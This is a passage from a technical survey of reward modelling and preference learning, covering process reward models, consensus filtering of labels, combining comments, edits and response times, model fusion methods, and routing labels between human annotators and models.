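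Agreement between two sources can be good evidence that a label is right. Suppose each source gives the right label for 60% of solutions, and otherwise picks one of eight wrong labels at random. They agree on the right label 36% of the time and on the same wrong label only 2% of the time. Filtering for agreement would keep 38% of the solutions, and 95% of their labels would be right.

Hard and soft labels did about equally well on a set of 3 million examples, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering reduced the set to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues think noise had hidden the difference. They also point out that soft labels give many correct steps a value below 1, which blurs the line between good and bad steps.

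The team's final models used consensus filtering with hard labels. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 78.3. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that helped label their data, scored 61.2 when prompted to find errors itself. The smaller PRM thus did better than the much larger judge, which suggests that rollouts added information the judge lacked.

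Human labels can be one of the two sources. Rizvi and colleagues report that the developers of two other PRMs, ThinkPRM and R-PRM, had a stronger model write out its checking of each solution, then kept only the texts whose verdicts matched PRM800K's human labels. This adds explanations, which PRM800K doesn't contain, but it only works where human step labels already exist.

### First-error detection in 2026

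Many newer verifiers write out their reasoning before labeling each step, and on ProcessBench this can matter more than the source of the training labels.

| Model | Training labels | Reasons first | ProcessBench F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised PRM, 14B | None | No | 48.4 | Gadetsky and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | No | 56.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Adjusted rollouts | No | 59.1 | Ding and colleagues |
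| SPRM, 4B | Final answers | No | 60.0 | Bao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge in agreement | No | 73.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | None | Yes | 74.3 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | Lean | Yes | 74.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Yes | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | People (PRM800K) | Yes | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
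| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | Yes | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |

"None" means no step labels for this task, since the commercial models' training data isn't public. Without training on such labels, Qwen3-4B matches the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM when allowed to reason first. Reasoning takes far more computation per solution than reading off a score at each step, so scoring PRMs may still be preferable for ranking thousands of candidates.

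PRM800K's human labels, collected in 2023, raised the same small model's score by almost 9 points, to within 2 points of the best commercial model in the comparison. Lean's labels barely changed the small model's score here. But on Hard2Verify, the commercial models scored between 81 and 86, while the model trained on PRM800K scored 63. Old human labels are evidently still useful for short solutions with a final answer but transfer poorly to long proofs.

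ProcessBench may have little room left to separate the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 87.9 for o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, and none of the four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested in 2026 exceeded it, though the prompts differed. Finding the first error is still an unsolved problem in general, since the same four models located it in only 47% to 49% of cases on PRMBench.

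### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

The calculation behind consensus filtering assumed that the two sources err independently. If both instead make the same mistake on 20% of solutions and err independently on the rest, with each still right 60% of the time overall, their agreement rises from 38% to 66% of solutions, but the share of agreed labels that are right falls from 95% to 69%. A developer who saw only the agreement rate would wrongly conclude that the labels had improved.

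Rollouts and judges are both likely to miss some flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer. Continuations of that reasoning tend to reach the right answer too, and a lenient judge may pass the flaw. If neither detects it, the solution passes the filter. The Qwen team's final PRMs found the error in only 54% and 58% of such solutions in ProcessBench, though this was better than any other PRM the team tested. Filtering may also make the training set easier to judge than the solutions the PRM will later score, because it removes those on which the sources disagree, which are probably harder.

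Using several models as judges doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol on 200 proofs with labels from Lean. The models labelled between 72% and 80% of the proofs correctly at every step. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong about the same proof less than once in 200, but they were all wrong about 26 of the proofs.

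Some proofs are harder than others, which would produce some overlap even among unrelated judges. The models may also share a blind spot, or the labels may be wrong for some of the 26, since the audit found sound steps among those marked as mathematical faults. The auditor can't settle this, because it was Claude Opus 5, one of the four models, reading proofs by other Claude models. A mathematician would have to read the 26 proofs to find out which explanation holds.

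## Combining comparisons, edits, comments and reading behaviour

Someone judging the ticket answer can prefer another answer, change "36 + 9" to "36 − 9", comment that the discount should come off the price, or reject the answer after a two-second glance. These actions are all evidence about the same judgement, but they produce different kinds of data, including text, choices and reading times. To use them together, a developer has to work out how much each should change the estimate of an answer's reward.

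### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common treatment, originally for robots. They model a person giving feedback as someone who picks one option from a set and tends to pick options with a high reward. A developer has to specify the set of options and a "grounding function" ψ, which links each option to behaviour that has a reward. A comment has no reward of its own, for example, but the answers that fit it do. The probability of picking option c is then

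P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / sum over all options c′ of exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The number β measures how reliable the source is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best option. When the options are two answers and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two answers | That answer |
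| Edit | The original and the edited version | That version |
| Comment | Everything the person might have written | The average answer that fits the comment |
| Thumbs up or down | Up, down | Up: the answer given. Down: the answer the person expected |
| Marking the best passage | Every passage of a given length | That passage |

What the model learns depends on which options we assume the person chose from. If the options for an edit are the original and the edited version, the edit shows only that the edited version is better. If the options are all possible answers, the edit implies that the edited version is about as good as an answer can be. That conclusion is too strong when the person fixed one sum and ignored the clumsy wording. Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming a set of options is risky because nobody observes the set. The options a person passed over also help us interpret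 comments. For example, a robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have told it to.

### Multiplying the evidence

If the signals are independent given the true reward, the probability of seeing all of them is the product of their separate probabilities. For two answers, this means multiplying odds. Suppose both answers are equally likely to be better before any signal arrives. A comparison that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, and a second signal that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. If both favour the same answer, the odds that it is better are 6 to 1, or about 86%.

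If both signals favour A, the odds for A are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%. If the comparison favours A and the second signal favours B, the odds for A are 4 / 1.5 = 2.7 to 1, or 73%. In the formula, if the better answer leads by one point of reward, the comparison has a β of log 4 = 1.39 and the second signal has a β of log 1.5 = 0.41, so the second signal counts for less than a third as much as the comparison.

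As with consensus filtering, the result is too confident if the signals' errors share a cause. Suppose each signal is right as often as before, but both tend to favour the longer answer, so they are wrong together on 12% of pairs instead of the 8% expected if their errors were independent.

| | Both right | Only the comparison right | Only the second right | Both wrong | Comparison right when they agree | Comparison right when they conflict |
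|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48% | 32% | 12% | 8% | 86% | 73% |
| Shared cause | 52% | 28% | 8% | 12% | 81% | 78% |

Agreement now raises the 80% from the comparison alone to 81%, but a developer who multiplied the odds would still report 86%. A more extreme case is a comment that an annotator writes to justify a choice. The comment nearly always agrees with the choice, so the true figure stays at about 80%, but counting the comment as a second 80% signal would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

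The framework can also help a developer choose what feedback to request next, by estimating which kind will reveal most about the reward for its cost. In simulated tasks, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. InstructGPT's developers also used demonstrations first and then comparisons. The kind of feedback people choose to give can also be informative. For example, someone who could have edited an answer but only clicked thumbs-down may have thought it beyond repair.

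### Comments and edits from real annotators

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project collected comments, edits and comparisons from people. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five of them each wrote a comment of 50 to 250 words on every answer, beginning with a verdict ranging from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Other annotators then edited the answer to fix the problems raised and summarised their changes.

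The team gave editors only the three comments whose verdicts agreed most closely, because outlying verdicts tended to be mistakes. It also left out answers that most annotators had called perfect, because they needed no edit, or not helpful, because they needed a complete rewrite. The final data contains comments on 81,642 answers and edits to 14,461.

Early in the project, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. A bad edit may still reflect the editor's sincere preference, so a reward model that treats every edit as an improvement would mix editors' preferences with those of the commenters. The team instead used 3,274 answers that had both a good and a bad edit to train a model to distinguish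 the two kinds of edit.

The project trained one model to write comments and another to revise answers based on those comments. In March 2025 the system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, just ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3. For that score, it produced many drafts, comments and revisions per request, so the result reflects extra computation as well as human feedback.

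The comparisons are in a companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40,476 of them. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers, said how much better one was, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The team trained several reward models on the data, leaving out comparisons whose ratings averaged to a tie. The models' best scores were 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about 10 points above earlier reward models.

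The paper reports a weighted kappa of 0.89, which is very high for judgements of this kind, after the team kept only the three closest judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. The figure shows that the filtered data is consistent, but it doesn't show that people usually agree this well.

The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) used this data to measure how much comments add to choices. It tested how well one annotator's choice, score and comment predict the majority's choice on the same pair. The choice alone supplied most of the information, and the score and comment added little. However, the test favours choices because each annotator's choice is counted in the majority vote.

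Comments were much more informative about strength of preference. Once the direction of a choice was known, the comment provided another 0.89 of a possible 1.58 bits about whether the preference was slight, moderate or strong. Some of that information may be repetition, since an annotator who writes "slightly better" is restating the score.

The survey also says that comments explain why annotators disagree, but its test of disagreement used the text of the two answers, not the comments. That text explained about 10% of the variation. The analysis supports using a comment to learn how strong a preference is or what to fix, but not counting it as another vote.

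### Translators' corrections

Translators who correct machine translations produce edits as part of their normal work. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) turned two existing collections of these corrections into preference pairs, with the corrected translation preferred to the raw one. In one pair, the machine had left "Turncoat" untranslated in a German sentence, and the translator replaced it with "Verräter". The training set had 100 pairs for each of eight target languages and required no new labelling.

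Some of these pairs contain no preference. In one English–German example in the paper, the two sentences are identical, presumably because the translator found nothing to correct.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of DPO. If A is the corrected translation and B the raw one,

loss = −log σ( β × [log π(A) − log π(B)] + α × log π(A) / log π(B) )

The last term is meant to give more weight to pairs with a clear preference. The paper describes it as growing when the policy already favours A, but in the printed formula it shrinks. Log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio is 0.5 if A has −10 and B has −20, and 2 if the values are swapped. The term reduces the loss most on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, which could still help if many of those pairs are noisy.

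Pokharel and colleagues report that their method ranked the preferred translation higher 16% more often than DPO did, on average. It did worse in English, which appears in the training data only as a source language. Both methods learned from the same corrections by real translators, so the gain is evidence for the loss function but provides little evidence on whether corrections are better labels than ordinary comparisons.

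### Why a fast choice suggests a strong preference

Response time is almost free to record. Its link to strength of preference comes from psychology, where the drift-diffusion model describes a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a rate μ, the difference between the two rewards, and the person decides when it reaches a threshold a on either side. Then

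P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aμ))

average decision time = (a / μ) × tanh(aμ)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale. The second adds information when the reward difference is so large that choices reveal little more about its size. With a = 1, raising the reward difference from 2 to 4 changes the probability of choosing A only from 98.2% to 99.97%, which would take a few hundred choices to detect. The same increase cuts the average decision time almost in half, from 0.48 to 0.25.

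If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals μ / a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used this relationship to find a person's favourite option within a fixed time. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated further decisions from the fitted models. Adding response times consistently reduced how often the wrong option was identified as the favourite. In separate tests on synthetic data, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when the options were close.

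Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved a more general result for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. The estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially when response times are used as well. This is because large rewards make choices almost certain, so the choices alone reveal little about how large the reward differences are. They also designed a loss function in which small mistakes in estimating the average decision time have very little effect on the estimated reward.

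Their method also did better than using choices alone in a test on pairs of generated images from a real dataset. The choices and response times were simulated with the drift-diffusion model, using an existing reward model's scores as the "true" scores. The test therefore shows that the method works if people decide as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but not whether annotators actually decide that way.

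### What happened with real response times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried response times from real annotators. People differ in speed, so their method compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's decisions. It assumes that a faster choice in the group reflects a stronger preference, but not by how much. Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. Write s₁ and s₂ for the reward model's gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the fast and slow comparison. Training then maximises

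exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

Gaps of 1.7 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one give a probability of 0.42, while swapping the gaps gives 0.17. The standard Bradley–Terry loss treats both cases the same. The method reduces to this loss when a group has only one comparison, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without response times.

On synthetic data with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The test on real data used MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four judgements per pair. Response times didn't help there, even after grouping comparisons by annotator and text length.

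Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's procedure is the cause. Annotators also had to state how strong their preference was, rate separate qualities and give reasons, so the recorded time would include much more than the decision. This is plausible, but many projects that collect detailed feedback will have the same problem. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also warns that crowdworkers' attention can wander, which would make their response times less reliable.

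Other signs of preference strength in the same dataset did better. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over ordinary training. Using the annotators' statements of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Training with the agreement ranking also matched the final score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement takes several judgements per pair, so a project that would otherwise collect only one might not save any money.

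### Predicted eye movements

Eye-tracking records where a reader looks and for how long. A reward model could use this data to learn which words held an annotator's attention, though a long look can mean interest, confusion or just an unfamiliar word. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, tested a version of this idea with predicted eye-tracking data. They used two existing models, trained on eye-tracking recordings of people reading English, to predict how long a reader would look at each word of an answer, then added those predictions to the reward model's text input.

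They trained reward models on two human preference datasets, OASST1 and HelpSteer2, each with about 6,000 examples. The table gives accuracy without gaze predictions and with the best variant they tried. The RewardBench column is for models trained on OASST1.

| Base model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% → 71.5% | 53.3% → 62.4% | 50.9% → 58.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% → 70.2% | 54.7% → 62.3% | 46.9% → 58.4% |
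| Mistral 7B | 66.3% → 71.0% | 54.1% → 58.7% | 41.2% → 60.5% |

Nearly every variant beat its baseline, although picking the best variant makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. The baselines were also weak. On RewardBench, two of the three did worse than guessing, which would get about half the pairs right.

The preferences came from people, but the gaze data are predictions computed from the same text that the reward model already receives, so they contain no information about how a particular annotator reacted. They may help the reward model find features of the text that it would otherwise need more data to find, or the extra inputs may help for reasons unrelated to reading. One could test this by replacing the predictions with meaningless numbers of the same kind and checking whether the gain disappears.

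Lopez-Cardona and colleagues predict gaze rather than record it because eye-trackers are expensive and have to be precise, and because gaze data raises privacy concerns. There is also no reader to record when the reward model scores new answers during training. Predicted gaze avoids all of these problems, but it does not capture the annotator's actual behaviour.

Developers need only a timer to collect response times. Comparing each annotator's times only with their own requires a record of how fast each person works, but with *ResponseRank* the developer can discard annotators' identities after forming the groups.

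### Six kinds of feedback at once

Combining more kinds of feedback doesn't always help. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds in ten control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or a car merge into traffic. Programs that knew the true reward generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for typical situations and comparisons between typical situations. The study used no language models or human annotators.

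The team trained a separate reward model on each kind of feedback, using 10,000 examples, and then trained a policy on each reward model. Scores and comparisons of typical situations generally gave the best policies, and scores also still worked well when the team added noise. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. But the best kinds may be the hardest to get from people, who would have to judge an abstract cluster of similar situations instead of something they can watch.

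The team combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the reward models' outputs, either equally or with more weight on the models with lower uncertainty. This is simpler than Jeon and colleagues' proposal to multiply likelihoods. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, a well-chosen subset seemed to work better than all six.

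The learned rewards' correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the resulting policies performed. In one task, policies came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true reward. A developer who adds a feedback source because it makes the reward model more accurate should therefore also check that it improves the policy.

These experiments also leave out the shared errors that make multiplied odds misleading. Metz and colleagues modelled mistakes as random noise, which partly cancels when several sources are averaged. But a person who misunderstands the task may give a bad rating, correction and comparison for the same reason, and averaging them would not remove the error.

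## Combining human judgements with those of models

Jeon and colleagues' rule for multiplying likelihoods assumes that a developer has several signals about the same pair of answers. But preference datasets now hold millions of pairs, and most pairs get a single label, so the developer has to choose whether a person or a model provides it. Developers can divide the pairs between people and models, or have people label a small set carefully and use models to extend those judgements to the rest. Model fusion, a separate line of work, combines answers from several models without collecting new human judgements.

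### Routing each pair to a person or a model

HyPER, which Miranda, Wang and colleagues described in *Hybrid Preferences* in 2025, learns to predict how well a reward model would perform if it were trained on a given mixture of human and model labels. It then looks for the mixture with the best predicted performance and sends each pair to a person or a model accordingly. It aims for a good reward model rather than the most accurate label for each pair. For example, if people label both poetry and tax questions more accurately than the model judge, but the reward model already handles poetry well, the human labels should go to the tax questions.

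Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures of human and model labels were better than those trained on either source alone. But Miranda and colleagues tested only reward models and best-of-N selection, so their results don't show that a policy trained on the mixtures would also improve.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) adds a third route, for labelling in e-commerce. The router estimates whether a model can label a case directly, whether reasoning first is likely to help, or whether both would be unreliable. If both would be unreliable, it sends the case to people, and their labels then serve as the reference for improving the system. This treats human labels as correct, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful when a rule is subjective.

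### Extending a small set of human labels

For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections. Each pair came with a label, and the problem was to find out which labels to trust. The first stage repeats a loop eight times:

1. People check a small number of pairs, producing "gold" labels. They can use search engines and language models, but must make the final judgement themselves.
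2. Models label other pairs, producing "silver" labels. A reward model trains on the silver labels, and the team tests it on the gold ones.
3. For each gold pair, a program retrieves similar unchecked pairs. It takes up to eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong, and fewer the more confident the reward model was in the right answer. A confidence of 0.6 brings in four pairs, and 0.9 brings in one.
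4. Several models label the retrieved pairs and vote. Their prompt includes similar pairs that people have already labelled, as examples.

The first stage produced about a million pairs. The second stage covers the rest without further human work. A pair stays if the best reward model so far agrees with its existing label. Otherwise, the models judge it again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provides a further test of agreement, much like the Qwen team's consensus filtering of step labels. The final training set has 26 million pairs.

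An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this set averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose to 88.6 when the team added discarded pairs with their labels reversed. This suggests that many of the original labels on those pairs were probably wrong.

### How much the human labels contributed

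In an earlier version of the project, training on another 12 million unchecked pairs didn't beat the starting reward model. Liu and colleagues compared ways of checking the data, using only the first round of the loop because repeating all eight would have taken too long. Having models check the labels without human examples raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-labelled pairs to the models' prompts scored 0.9 points higher than plain model labelling.

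A second experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

| Annotators' materials | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full checking rules | 74.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on those subsets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement is therefore too small to be evidence of a benefit. The 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is much larger, but people, search engines and models all contributed to it. So the experiments support paying people to investigate answers, but give little support to replacing models' choices with quick human ones.

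### UltraFeedback

Before Skywork's project, much open work on preference training drew on *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset whose labels came from a single model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a family's writing style wouldn't signal quality.

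GPT-4 scored all four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. Averaging each answer's four scores and comparing the averages gives about 340,000 preference pairs.

The team also trained one reward model on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels alone and another on those labels plus three public datasets of human preferences, then measured how often each predicted people's choices.

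| Test set | UltraFeedback only | With human preference data | Human data from this source in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

The human data helped only on tests from the same sources as the added training data. The reward model may have learned the habits of particular groups of annotators, or the kinds of text they judged, without getting better at predicting human preferences in general. Only one test set came from a new source, which is too few to settle this.

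### Fusing answers from several models

Model fusion tries to pass the strengths of several source models to one policy. *Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) kept UltraFeedback's prompts but discarded its answers and GPT-4's scores. Ten source models each wrote five new answers per prompt, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best of the 50. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, also wrote five answers, and ArmoRM picked the best and worst of those.

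The obvious next step is to run DPO with the best source answer as the preferred one and the policy's worst answer as the rejected one. This works badly, because the policy gives other models' text a much lower probability than its own. The team's method, WRPO, therefore blends two preferred answers. Write S for the best source answer, A and B for the policy's own best and worst, and m(y) for β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the implied reward in DPO. Then

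loss = −log σ( α × m(S) + (1 − α) × m(A) − m(B) )

The weight α starts at 0, which gives ordinary DPO on the policy's own answers, and rises to 0.1 during training. Suppose S leads B by 1.0 in implied reward and A leads B by 0.2. At α = 0.1 the combined lead is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the source answer contributes less than half of it.

On AlpacaEval 2, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, and the score is a win rate corrected for length. WRPO scored 55.9%, compared with 50.7% for DPO on the policy's own answers. On Arena-Hard, they scored 46.2% and 40.2%. Both policies had first learned to imitate the best source answers on a third of the prompts, so these gains come only from using source answers in the preference stage. Removing the policy's own best answer from the loss lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.3 points, and by 25.8 points for a policy that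 had skipped the imitation stage.

### Weighting every source

WRPO uses only the best source answer to each prompt. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FuseRL*, keep all the sources and weight them by the reward of their best answer:

weight of source i = exp(rᵢ / α) / sum over all sources k of exp(rₖ / α)

Here α is a temperature, and lowering it puts more weight on the best source. If four sources earn rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and α is 1, their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Each source's best and worst answers form a preference pair, and the total loss is the weighted sum of the DPO losses on the four pairs. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, the policy can't lower its loss just by learning to recognise which model wrote which answer.

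Training on all four sources, rather than only the best source for each prompt, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 67.1% to 70.1% with DPO. The gains were 5.9 points with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and 8.7 points with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning. On Arena-Hard, the DPO version's plain win rate didn't improve (57.5% against 57.6%), but its style-corrected win rate rose by 1.5 points.

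### Fusing probabilities

Source models can supply more than text. *InfiFPO* (2025) also uses the probability that each source model gives to an answer, and puts it where DPO normally has the starting policy. Write ℓ(y) for the policy's average log-probability per token of answer y, and f(y) for the source's. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ℓ(A) − f(A)] − β × [ℓ(B) − f(B)] )

Averaging over tokens is necessary because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the policy's average log-probability is 0.2 higher for A than for B, while the source's is 0.8 higher. With β = 2.5, the loss is −log σ(2.5 × (0.2 − 0.8)), or about 1.7. The policy therefore learns fastest from pairs where this difference is larger for the source than for the policy. In ordinary DPO, by contrast, the loss starts at 0.69 for every pair.

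A poor source could push the policy the wrong way. The method prevents this by keeping each source's probability at or above the starting policy's for the preferred answer, and at or below it for the rejected one. If there are several sources, it uses the one whose probability differs most from the policy's. Training without these limits and the per-token averaging made the policy slightly worse.

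With five sources, the average score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, rose from 79.95 to 83.33 on 11 benchmarks. Most of that gain doesn't depend on fusing probabilities, since imitation followed by ordinary DPO reached 82.67 and WRPO reached 82.80.

### What several sources add

| Method | Measure | One source | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 48.9% | 55.9% (ten) |
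| FuseRL with DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 67.1% (the best for each prompt) | 70.1% (four) |
| *InfiFPO* | Average of 11 benchmarks | 81.5 | 83.3 (five) |

Adding sources helped each time, but the effect of their number is hard to separate from the effect of their quality. With Gemma 2 27B as its only source, WRPO scored 48.9%, below the 50.7% that DPO reached on the policy's own answers. The step from five sources to ten added Mistral Large, which wrote 28% of all the winning answers and might alone explain much of the gain from that step.

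The scores may also overstate how good the fused policies are. WRPO's policy narrowly beat all ten of its sources on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard it won only 46.2% of comparisons, while Mistral Large, one of those sources, won 70.4%. Given this gap, the small model has probably learned, in part, the style that AlpacaEval 2 rewards.

The sources in these methods are models, and a reward model selects the preferred answers. WRPO, for example, takes answers from ten models but ranks them all with one reward model. Human preferences affect the result only through the data used to train the reward model and the sources, so none of these methods combines people's views.

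### Whose preferences survive

People's views can also disappear from datasets with human labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels usually have no "true" value, because annotators can legitimately want different things. A filter that tests for consistency treats these differences as errors. Suppose 70% of users want short answers and 30% want detailed ones. A reward model trained on everyone's labels will favour short answers, and the filter will remove or reverse many pairs in which someone chose the detailed answer. Skywork's annotators had notes on how controversial each pair was, but every pair still ends up with one preferred answer.

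An alternative is to keep a separate set of labels for each person and have a model guess most of them from a profile. The guesses will be better for some people than for others, so the developer must decide whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, an October paper, give a formula for the value of asking someone about one pair:

value ≈ (s / M) × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

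The first factor is the expected improvement. M is the number of pairs per person, and s is the expected squared error of the model's guess, which the WAPA method estimates using three other models. If the model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers answer A and the other models' average is 30%, s is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If their average is also 90%, s is 0.09.

The other factors determine how much each person's improvement counts. The weight w is higher for members of a group that the developer wants to prioritise. U measures how accurately the dataset represents the person so far, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and ε is a constant, here 0.5. When ρ is 1, U has no effect. When ρ is −5, someone at U = 0.77 counts 1.8 times as much as someone at U = 0.90, because (1.40 / 1.27)⁶ = 1.8. Doubling w for the better-represented person would slightly more than offset this difference.

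The team tested this on fictional people with synthetic preferences, using enough human labels for 20% of the pairs. With ρ at 1, doubling the weight of a random tenth of the people gave that group more than a third of the labels. The group's preferences were represented 9 to 10 percentage points better than under equal weights, but everyone else's were represented less well. Keeping the doubled weight but setting ρ to −5 reduced the group's gain to about 4 points and lowered the average over all people by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

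These choices made much less difference after training. The team trained policies on two of the collections under four settings of the weights, and no measure of how well the policies predicted preferences varied by more than 0.13 points. Choosing informative pairs mattered more. With one setting, WAPA's 20% of human labels recovered 75% to 86% of the average gain that a full set would have brought. BAL-PM, an earlier method for choosing pairs, recovered 50% to 59%, although the absolute difference between the two methods was at most about half a point.

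In a small test with 13 human raters, the policy trained with WAPA's labels ranked about as well on average as one trained on all the true labels, though the policy trained on true labels came first more often. The raters judged whether answers suited a fictional person rather than themselves. If all the models rely on the same false stereotype about someone, their agreement makes s small, and WAPA is unlikely to query that person.

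### Where human corrections help and where they harm

Routing works only if people and models make different mistakes and the router can tell where each is likely to be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions on 3,957 questions with known answers, including questions about spotting deception, checking facts and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. The human answer was the most common one among three online raters, and the model was a version of Claude Sonnet.

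| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A perfect router would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. Always taking the human answer would be less accurate than always taking the model's. A router that recovered half of the useful human corrections, but also overrode the model in 40% of the cases where only the model was right, would gain 6.35 points and lose 6.2, so it would barely improve on the model alone.

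Real routers did about as badly. The team tried 260 combinations of dataset, model, human condition and way of measuring confidence. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, the routers averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. The routers relied mainly on confidence, which separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well (the AUC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters).

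People corrected the model relatively often on questions about deception, but the model was often right where people were wrong on bias and fairness. If this pattern holds on new data, a developer might do better to assign whole subjects to either people or the model than to decide question by question.

People corrected a model's errors less often when they had help from that model. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them, and human accuracy on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy didn't reveal these drops, since it went from 62.5% to 61.7% in the first condition and rose to 64.5% in the second. Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons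 between conditions and don't prove that the help caused the change.

The finding is relevant to Skywork's annotators, who labelled best when they could use language models. Their labels improved the reward model's average score, but that average doesn't show whether the annotators became less likely to catch the language models' mistakes. Skywork required them to use a search engine for factual claims, which may have partly protected them. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

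### Do model labels pass on model biases?

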